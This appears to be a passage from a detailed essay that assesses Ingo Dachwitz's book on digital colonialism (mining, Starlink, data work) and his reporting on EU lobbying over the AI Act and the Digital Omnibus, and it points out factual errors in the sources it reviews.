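Another figure should not be used as it stands. In a passage about Big Tech's profits, Burghard quotes the authors' estimate that Africa lost 88.6 billion dollars to tax avoidance in 2022. The UN trade body UNCTAD had published the same number in 2020 as an estimate of all illicit capital flight from Africa, not of tax avoidance by technology companies.

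The historical link is clearest in mining. Almost three quarters of the world's cobalt, which is used in rechargeable batteries, comes from the Democratic Republic of Congo, where almost three quarters of the population live on less than 2.15 dollars a day. People lose their homes to new mines without warning, others risk their lives underground, and waste poisons the surroundings, while most of the profit goes abroad. In the 19th century, the Belgian king Leopold II had the same region plundered for ivory and rubber. Electric cars also need these batteries, so not all of today's demand is digital.

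Companies in Chile and Argentina extract lithium, another battery metal, by pumping salty water into large basins and leaving it in the sun for up to two years, until 95 percent of the water has evaporated. This lowers the groundwater in an already very dry region. Bolivia wanted to build the whole production chain at home, up to the finished battery. It made agreements with German companies in the 2010s, but these failed because the terms favoured the Germans too strongly and Bolivia did not get a credible commitment to local battery production. It now works with companies from China, Russia and India.

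### Cables and satellites

Dachwitz and Hilbig argue that whoever owns the cables and satellites can keep poorer countries dependent. Abeba Birhane and Esther Mwema support the point about cables, arguing in the Mozilla Foundation's *New research proposed undersea cables in Africa exemplify digital colonialism* that Western companies build and own Africa's internet infrastructure with little African participation.

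The satellite case is easier to check in detail, because ten pages of it appear in *Big Tech und drumherum* (2025), an issue of FIfF-Kommunikation, a German journal on computing and society. Starlink, owned by Elon Musk's rocket company SpaceX, provides internet through thousands of small satellites in low orbits, and customers need a terminal to receive the signal. Musk presents the service as a way to close the digital divide, the gap between people with and without internet access.

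In Paraguay the terminal cost 500 dollars and the service 52 dollars a month, about twice the price of a terrestrial broadband connection. The figures come from TEDIC, a Paraguayan digital rights organisation. A customer would therefore pay about 1,120 dollars in the first year, against roughly 310 for the terrestrial service. Conatel expected that hardly anyone would be able to afford it, in the cities or in remote areas. (The authors call Conatel an internet provider and Starlink's local partner. It is in fact Paraguay's telecommunications regulator, which makes its doubts more interesting.)

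The comparison matters less in places without cable, which are the places Musk says he wants to reach. The book relies here on Jonathan Hillman, a US policy adviser, who is pessimistic because an average African village has fewer than 500 inhabitants, who could perhaps pay two or three dollars each. But if that amount is monthly, 26 people paying two dollars each would cover the Paraguayan fee. A whole village sharing one terminal would have a slow connection, and somebody would still have to buy the equipment. Even so, these prices alone are not enough to show that Starlink will mainly serve wealthy people in remote places, as the book concludes.

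Starlink can't easily charge low prices because its satellites last only about five years. Steve Song, a South African expert on internet infrastructure, estimated that 12,000 of them would cost 19 billion dollars to build and launch. The company would then have to replace 2,400 a year, for 3.9 billion. It had 3 million customers in May 2024, though it had told investors to expect 20 million by 2022. It has gained many more customers since then, so the authors' doubts about whether the business can survive now look less convincing.

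Song expected such networks to be profitable only with military customers. The Pentagon was already working with Starlink, and the US Air Force had tested it with fighter and tanker aircraft. In 2022 Musk activated the service for Ukraine within twelve hours of a public request from a minister. Later that year he refused to enable it for a drone attack on Russia's Black Sea Fleet. The United States has since bought 400 to 500 terminals for Ukraine that nobody can restrict or switch off. The book cites media reports that the German armed forces broke off talks with Starlink because Musk was so unpredictable.

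China started late, merging two smaller projects into a network called Guowang in 2020 and launching the first satellites in 2024. Dachwitz and Hilbig put its planned size at up to 26,000 satellites, about twice the number in China's filings with the UN's telecommunications agency. They mention a factory in Wuhan that can build 240 satellites a year. At that rate, building even the smaller number would take more than fifty years, so China would need many more factories to catch up. Daniel Voelsen of the German Institute for International and Security Affairs fears that the rivalry could split the internet into two spheres, with the operators deciding what passes between them.

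Much of this concerns rich countries too. Voelsen warns that even Germany could lose democratic control over its digital infrastructure. The authors answer that the consequences would be far worse for countries that already depend on others for their networks.

### What should change

Dachwitz and Hilbig describe the book as an "analysis and indictment", not a guide to resistance, according to the review in Goethe-Institut's *Is Digital Better?* They ask for a fundamental rethink of economic, labour and trade policy, which is a broad demand rather than a detailed programme. In the afterword, Ávila sets out ten steps towards a world without digital colonialism and imagines the year 2050 without Big Tech.

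In his talk, Dachwitz told WACC that one of the most promising measures is a law that makes technology companies liable for working conditions at their contractors, as campaigners have long demanded for mining and manufacturing. He also pointed to workers who organise themselves. Kenyan data workers founded the Data Labelers Association because existing unions did not represent them, and moderators from Berlin and Nairobi published a joint manifesto in 2023.

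Dachwitz thinks regulation alone will not be enough. He wants investment in non-commercial networks such as Mastodon, and he recommends studying how the Māori in New Zealand are trying to build AI under their own control, without handing their cultural data to outside companies. Liability would probably help the people in the book most directly, because it gives Meta or OpenAI a reason to care what Sama does. Mastodon would free users from advertising and from algorithms that reward anger, but people would still have to review violent posts there.

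### Reception and the dispute over the word

The book was nominated for the German Non-Fiction Prize in 2025. The jury wrote that the authors do "an impressive job" of exposing the other side of digitalisation and dismantle the myth of "immaterial, neutral technology" (Deutscher Sachbuchpreis, *Digitaler Kolonialismus*). The Goethe-Institut reviewer was also favourable and found little hope in the book beyond the workers' resistance and the afterword. (The reviewer misattributes Nkunzimana's remark about losing faith in humanity to William.) The editors of FIfF-Kommunikation called the book well worth reading.

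The book's title is easier to criticize than its reporting. Colonialism meant conquest, foreign rule and mass killing, and the authors themselves recall the slave trade and the German genocide of the Herero and Nama. It is debatable whether the same word fits underpaid office work in Nairobi.

They answer that they are tracing a continuity, and that the old order never fully ended. This is convincing for Congo, where foreign companies still take the region's wealth and leave its people poor. It is less convincing for data work. When Amazon needed people to transcribe recordings from its smart speakers, it used workers in India and Costa Rica, but also in Romania and the United States. Low wages explain much of where this work is done. Sama was wrong not to tell Nkunzimana what he was signing up for, but he applied for the job and could leave it, which forced labourers under Leopold could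 not do.

"Neo-colonialism" would answer most of the objection, since Nkrumah used it for control without conquest. The authors use "digital neo-colonialism" in a heading of their introduction but chose the stronger word for the cover. In their defence, William uses it too. He told them that he and his colleagues know from their own history what to call such treatment: "It's colonialism, digital colonialism." Europeans should hesitate to tell him his word is wrong, although his choice does not settle whether the comparison is accurate.

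The authors do object when others stretch the term. Wolfram Weimer, Germany's minister of state for culture, accused AI companies of "digital colonialism" for training their models on European works without permission. Hilbig and Dachwitz (2026) replied in *Nein, Europa ist keine Kolonie von Big Tech* that Europe's dependence is real but that calling it a colony denies historical injustice. They concede that Amazon, Microsoft and Google share three quarters of the world's cloud business, but argue that Europe also profits from the exploitation. The EU made Congo a strategic partner for raw materials in 2023 despite well-documented child labour and evictions, and the number of digital devices per person in western Europe rose from 5.6 to 9.4 between 2018 and 2023.

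Ávila disagrees with them on this point. In an interview for Green European Journal's *Digital Colonialism* (2026), she said she saw it as one percent against the other 99, and had never seen it as South against North. She counts Europeans and North Americans among the colonised, even if that makes them uncomfortable. By her definition, Weimer was using the word correctly.

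## Lobbying, the AI Act and the Digital Omnibus

Since late 2025 Dachwitz has reported on plans to loosen the GDPR, which he and Hilbig count among Europe's defences against Big Tech. On 19 November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital laws. One part amends the AI Act, and the other, the data omnibus, would change the GDPR and other data laws.

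His signed articles on lobbying over AI and data rules focus on this package. Two groups that monitor lobbyists, Corporate Europe Observatory in Brussels and LobbyControl in Germany, provide the fullest record of the earlier lobbying over the AI Act itself.

### Lobbying over the AI Act

The Commission's 2021 draft of the AI Act contained little on general-purpose AI models (also called foundation models), which can do many different tasks, like the one behind ChatGPT. When the EU considered duties for the companies developing these models, they opposed this and wanted the duties to fall on whoever put a model to a risky use. In February 2023, Corporate Europe Observatory judged the campaign a success in *The lobbying ghost in the machine*, because Parliament and the member states had both postponed the question.

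The success ended that June, when Parliament voted for rules on foundation models. The dispute then moved to closed negotiations between the EU institutions, which Corporate Europe Observatory's *Byte by byte* (2023) covers. The German, French and Italian governments opposed binding rules. Philipp Hacker, a law professor, told a press briefing at the Science Media Center (2024) that their opposition had very probably failed and that minimum rules for foundation models had survived. The German industry association Bitkom (2023) complained that the deal went too far on generative AI.

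The next dispute was over the code of practice, which sets out how developers can meet these duties. In early 2025 Meta called a draft "regulatory overreach" in a confidential lobby paper. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access* reports that model developers had their own workshops during the drafting, and argues that they weakened the code. Meyer (2025) reported in *Don't water down Europe's AI rules to please Trump, EU lawmakers warn* that lawmakers who had helped to shape the AI Act also worried that the EU might weaken its rules under pressure from US companies and the Trump administration. But Meta refused to sign the final code, so it evidently did not get everything it wanted.

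By the two watchdogs' count, the technology industry spent 97 million euros on lobbying in Brussels in 2021, 113 million in 2023 and 151 million in 2025. According to *Sharp rise in lobbying expenditure*, companies declare their spending in ranges, and the watchdogs took the lowest value of each, except in the smallest range, where they used the midpoint. The real total is therefore probably higher. Meta spent the most, 10 million euros. The industry employed the equivalent of 890 full-time lobbyists, more than the 720 members of the European Parliament.

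Access to EU policymakers was just as uneven. In 2023, 66 percent of the meetings that members of Parliament held on AI were with corporate interests, as were 86 percent of those held by senior Commission officials, according to Social Europe's *Big Tech lobbying is derailing the AI Act*.

None of these figures measures influence. The spending covers every EU digital law, so nobody can tell how much of it went on the AI Act, and a meeting does not show whether the official was persuaded. The foundation model rules survived strong opposition from industry and three large governments, but they might have been stricter without it. Showing influence would require tracing a particular change in the text to a particular request, and even then a government may have wanted the same change for its own reasons.

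### Three proposals in the Digital Omnibus

The day after the Commission presented its package, Dachwitz and Daniel Leisegang, co-editor-in-chief of netzpolitik.org, explained it in *Was plant die EU-Kommission bei KI und Datenschutz?* (2025), a list of nine questions and answers. Three of the proposals it covers matter most for AI.

The first would delay the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, which fall into two groups. Annex III lists sensitive uses such as hiring, migration control and biometric surveillance. Annex I covers AI in products that already need safety checks, such as machinery and medical devices. The Commission wanted the duties to start some months after it confirmed that the necessary technical standards were available, with a latest start date for each group.

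| High-risk systems | Original date | Date given by Dachwitz and Leisegang | Latest date in the Commission's proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annex III (sensitive uses) | 2 August 2026 | December 2027 | 2 December 2027 |
| Annex I (products) | 2 August 2027 | December 2028 | 2 August 2028 |

Their second date is wrong by four months, as the European Commission's *Vorschlag für eine Verordnung des Europäischen Parlaments und des Rates* (2025) shows. They also place AI in the justice system under Annex I, although it belongs to Annex III. The wrong date slightly affects their claim that the Commission went beyond the German and French governments, which had asked for a twelve-month delay. That is true of Annex III, but the delay for Annex I was exactly twelve months.

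In the second proposal, the Commission wanted to write into law that companies can rely on "legitimate interest" to train AI on personal data. The GDPR allows a company to process personal data without consent if its legitimate interest outweighs the interests of the people concerned, and it is up to those people to object. Meta and LinkedIn already train models on their users' data on this ground, and Dachwitz and Leisegang complain that both made objecting so cumbersome that few people would manage it. A German consumer organisation made an urgent application to a court in Cologne to stop Meta, but lost.

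Dachwitz and Leisegang call the proposal a free pass for AI companies, which is too strong, because the Commission's draft kept an exception for cases in which a person's interests outweigh the company's and included a right to object. Their better argument comes from the law professor Paulina Jo Pesch, who points out that AI companies usually cannot tell whose data they are processing or whether it includes sensitive information. A company can hardly weigh its interests against those of people it cannot identify. The right to object is also weak, since people can use it only if they know a company has their data.

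The third proposal would narrow the definition of personal data. Pseudonymised data would no longer count as personal for a company unlikely to be able to identify the people behind it. The Commission relied on a September 2025 ruling by the EU's highest court, but critics said the proposal went far beyond that ruling. The privacy group noyb compared the idea to a gun law that applies only if a gun owner volunteers that he intends to shoot someone.

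Dachwitz and Leisegang argue against this change by pointing out that their outlet identified EU officials from location data. But this doesn't quite show that the new definition would have exempted data brokers, because a broker could identify people with the same simple methods the reporters used. The practical danger lies in enforcement, since a regulator would have to establish which people each company can identify, and brokers would have a strong incentive to dispute the findings.

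The package would also let companies refuse people's requests to see their own data if the requests are for purposes other than data protection. Uber drivers have used such requests to defend their rights as workers. In *Datenmissbrauch am Arbeitsplatz könnte bald schwerer aufzudecken sein*, Turki (2026) reports on a European Trade Union Institute study that found the plans would weaken employees' data rights.

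### Dachwitz's case against the package

Dachwitz gave his own opinion on the day of the announcement, in the commentary *Auf Crash-Kurs mit digitalen Grundrechten* (2025). He thinks the GDPR as it stands burdens the wrong people. Small companies, club volunteers and bloggers often feel overwhelmed by it, he writes, while Big Tech has plenty of lawyers and still refuses to comply. He blames this mainly on slow enforcement, but also on the text of the law.

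He adds that the largest companies budget for their fines, since a few billion euros mean little to a firm with a yearly profit of 100 billion dollars. The point is fair, but he wrongly writes that the Commission imposes these fines. Under the GDPR, national authorities do. A month later, in the interview *Beim Datenschutz ist Deutschland inzwischen dem Silicon Valley näher als dem Rest der EU* (2025), Max Schrems, the lawyer who chairs noyb, told him that he no longer put any hope in those authorities. Schrems also wanted to reform the GDPR, but in a very different way from the Commission.

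Dachwitz mainly objects that the package helps the wrong companies. The Commission wanted Europe to catch up in AI, but US and Chinese firms dominate the market, and at the press conference the Commission could not explain how weaker data protection would help their European competitors. He also rejects the idea of an AI race. He argues that Big Tech sets the rules of that race, so by joining it Europe lets the United States win, just when Europe wants to become more independent.

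He also objects to the procedure, because an omnibus is for technical changes and simplifications, and only weeks earlier the Commission had promised an orderly review of the GDPR in 2026. But he welcomes the package's plans to merge four laws on the use of data into one, put the rules on cookies in one place, and let companies report security incidents to a single office.

The commentary is less careful in places. Dachwitz compares the Commission's talk of "simplification" to the language of Trump and Putin. The comparison is hard to justify, because the Commission published its proposal in full and Parliament can reject it. He also writes that many Europeans probably want less AI in their lives, but the survey he links to asked whether people wanted Meta to train AI on their personal data, which even someone who uses a chatbot every day could oppose.

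### The case for it

Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible, argued that Europe has to adapt to changing technologies and markets. She said less bureaucracy and better access to data would help small businesses and start-ups, and people's fundamental rights would remain fully protected. The German and French governments also expected deregulation to bring innovation that would make Europe more independent. The BVDW, a German association of digital businesses, welcomed the relief for smaller companies in its lobby register entry *Anpassung der KI-Verordnung im Rahmen des Digital Omnibus für mehr Praxistauglichkeit* (2025). It was less sure about the package as a whole, which it feared would add complexity. Bitkom wanted the Commission to go further.

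The best argument concerns the delay, which Virkkunen justified by saying the standards were not ready. They were indeed late, and without them companies have to guess how to meet the law's requirements. A wrong guess hurts small companies most. Dachwitz and Leisegang consider it obvious that the Commission wanted to give European companies time to catch up. Both motives are plausible, but either way job applicants and migrants must wait 16 months longer for the law's protection.

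Dachwitz's argument about AI training is weaker than it first appears. US companies have the most data and the biggest models, but they were already training on personal data under "legitimate interest", and courts had let them, so a clearer law would change less for them. A European start-up that cannot pay for years of litigation might gain more from legal certainty. But a clear permission would also protect Meta from future lawsuits, and Meta has billions of users' posts to train on while the start-up has none. Nobody has good numbers on which effect is larger, because the Commission made its proposal without a full impact assessment.

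Dachwitz rejects the AI race, but if Europe does not compete, it will depend on American or Chinese AI, which he also wants to avoid. He agrees with Germany's digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, that Europe must build technology as well as regulate it. He complains that neither Berlin nor Brussels has a plan for technology that serves people, but he does not offer one in the commentary either.

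### What has become of the package

Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, reached a deal on the AI part of the Digital Omnibus in May 2026. The deal loosened some duties for industry and added a ban on apps that make sexualised deepfakes, as Glismann and Köver (2026) reported in *EU-Parlament und Rat einigen sich auf gelockerte Pflichten für die Industrie*. Parliament dealt with the text at its June session, according to the Council of the EU's *Ergebnis der ersten Lesung des Europäischen Parlaments* (2026). The amendment has been in force since 27 July 2026, six days before the first high-risk duties would have applied. Those duties now apply from 2 December 2027 for Annex III and 2 August 2028 for Annex I.

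The data omnibus has taken longer, and Dachwitz has followed the lobbying over it. In June 2026 he reported on cookie banners in *Deutschland und Google wollen Cookie-Banner retten* (2026). The Commission had revived an idea from Parliament's version of the failed ePrivacy Regulation: browsers would send people's tracking preferences to websites as a signal, and all websites except those of news media would have to obey. A leaked Council draft deleted the whole article. Dachwitz credits this to lobbying by the tracking industry and to resistance from governments including those of Germany and France. (In November he had called the Commission's cookie plans half-baked. By June the signals were the one proposal in the package that he thought would mainly help users.)

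The leaked draft proves that the article was gone, but not that Google's lobbying removed it. The governments feared harm to the European economy, which gave them their own reason to drop it. German experience supports Dachwitz's view that voluntary signals fail. Germany created a legal framework for consent managers, programs that handle people's cookie choices, but let websites ignore them. So far the federal data protection commissioner has certified only one.

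In September, Dachwitz (2026) returned to AI training in *Datenschützer warnen vor Pauschalerlaubnis für KI-Training*. The article describes a draft by Ireland, which had taken over the Council's rotating presidency. The draft revived the Commission's idea that AI training should normally count as a legitimate interest, after Cyprus had removed it in the first half of the year. Germany had pushed for the rule, arguing that it could help European AI companies. Schrems called the rule the "digital expropriation" of Europeans and warned that it could cover AI for manipulation or killer drones.

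Dachwitz balances these quotations by noting that even the EU's board of data protection authorities accepts that AI training can be lawful without consent, and that lawyers disagree about whether the companies' interests would always prevail. Schrems's examples need the same caution, because a legal ground for using data does not override other laws, and the AI Act already bans some kinds of manipulation. Schrems's stronger point is that the draft would privilege AI, whatever its purpose, over every other technology. Ströbele Romero (2026) reports in *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* that Bulgaria, Latvia and Estonia also objected to the GDPR favouring a particular technology.

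The member states agreed their position on 21 October 2026. Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, sets out its main points:

- Companies may train AI on personal data under "legitimate interest", and people have a right to object.
- The definition of personal data formally stays the same, but new rules on pseudonymised data would make AI training easier.
- Websites do not have to obey browser signals. They need no consent for some cookies, such as those that measure audiences, and must wait four months before asking someone again.

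Germany voted against this position, together with Austria and Estonia, although it had got what it wanted on AI training and browser signals. It wanted an impact assessment and thought three months without a new cookie request was enough. Shortly before, it had also proposed exempting certain companies, non-profit organisations and individuals from the GDPR as "low-risk" processors. This would relieve some of the small organisations whose burden Dachwitz complains about. Much would depend on who counts as low-risk, because even a small data broker can hold billions of location records.

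Duffy (2026) writes in *Die Kampagne von Big Tech gegen den Datenschutz in Europa* that LobbyControl sees a massive campaign by Big Tech, with support from Germany and Ireland, behind the data omnibus. The German vote complicates this account, because Germany lost after seeking looser rules than the Council adopted.

Parliament plans to settle its position in February 2027, and only then can negotiations with the Council begin. Its two lead negotiators disagree openly and have more than 1,500 amendments to work through. Marina Kaljurand, a Social Democrat, says there can be no compromises on data protection. Aura Salla, a conservative who used to run Meta's EU affairs, wants a "real deregulation agenda" and believes Europe will never have leading technology companies unless it lets them use data.

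### Which harms the texts cover

Dachwitz's articles on the omnibus attribute the harms of AI mainly to data and market power. He writes that companies train models on personal information without asking, that people cannot tell where their information will reappear, and that a few US firms grow stronger. He and Leisegang also mention AI in hiring, migration control and video surveillance, but only to explain which rules the Commission wanted to delay.

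The articles do not examine AI systems that act against their developers' intentions, or that help people carry out cyberattacks or build weapons. Other writers have discussed these dangers on netzpolitik.org. In the commentary *Verantwortungslose KI-Panik* (2026), Tomas Rudl complains that the AI industry has warned of them for years while little has improved, and he calls on the companies to take real responsibility. In the guest commentary *Künstliche Intelligenz ist kein Naturereignis* (2026), Matthias Spielkamp argues that the real risk of losing control arises when media and politicians echo the companies' warnings.

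Those are Rudl's and Spielkamp's views, and Dachwitz's silence in these articles is not evidence that he shares them. The AI Act addresses the most serious of these dangers by placing duties on the developers of the most capable models, and the omnibus did not postpone those duties.
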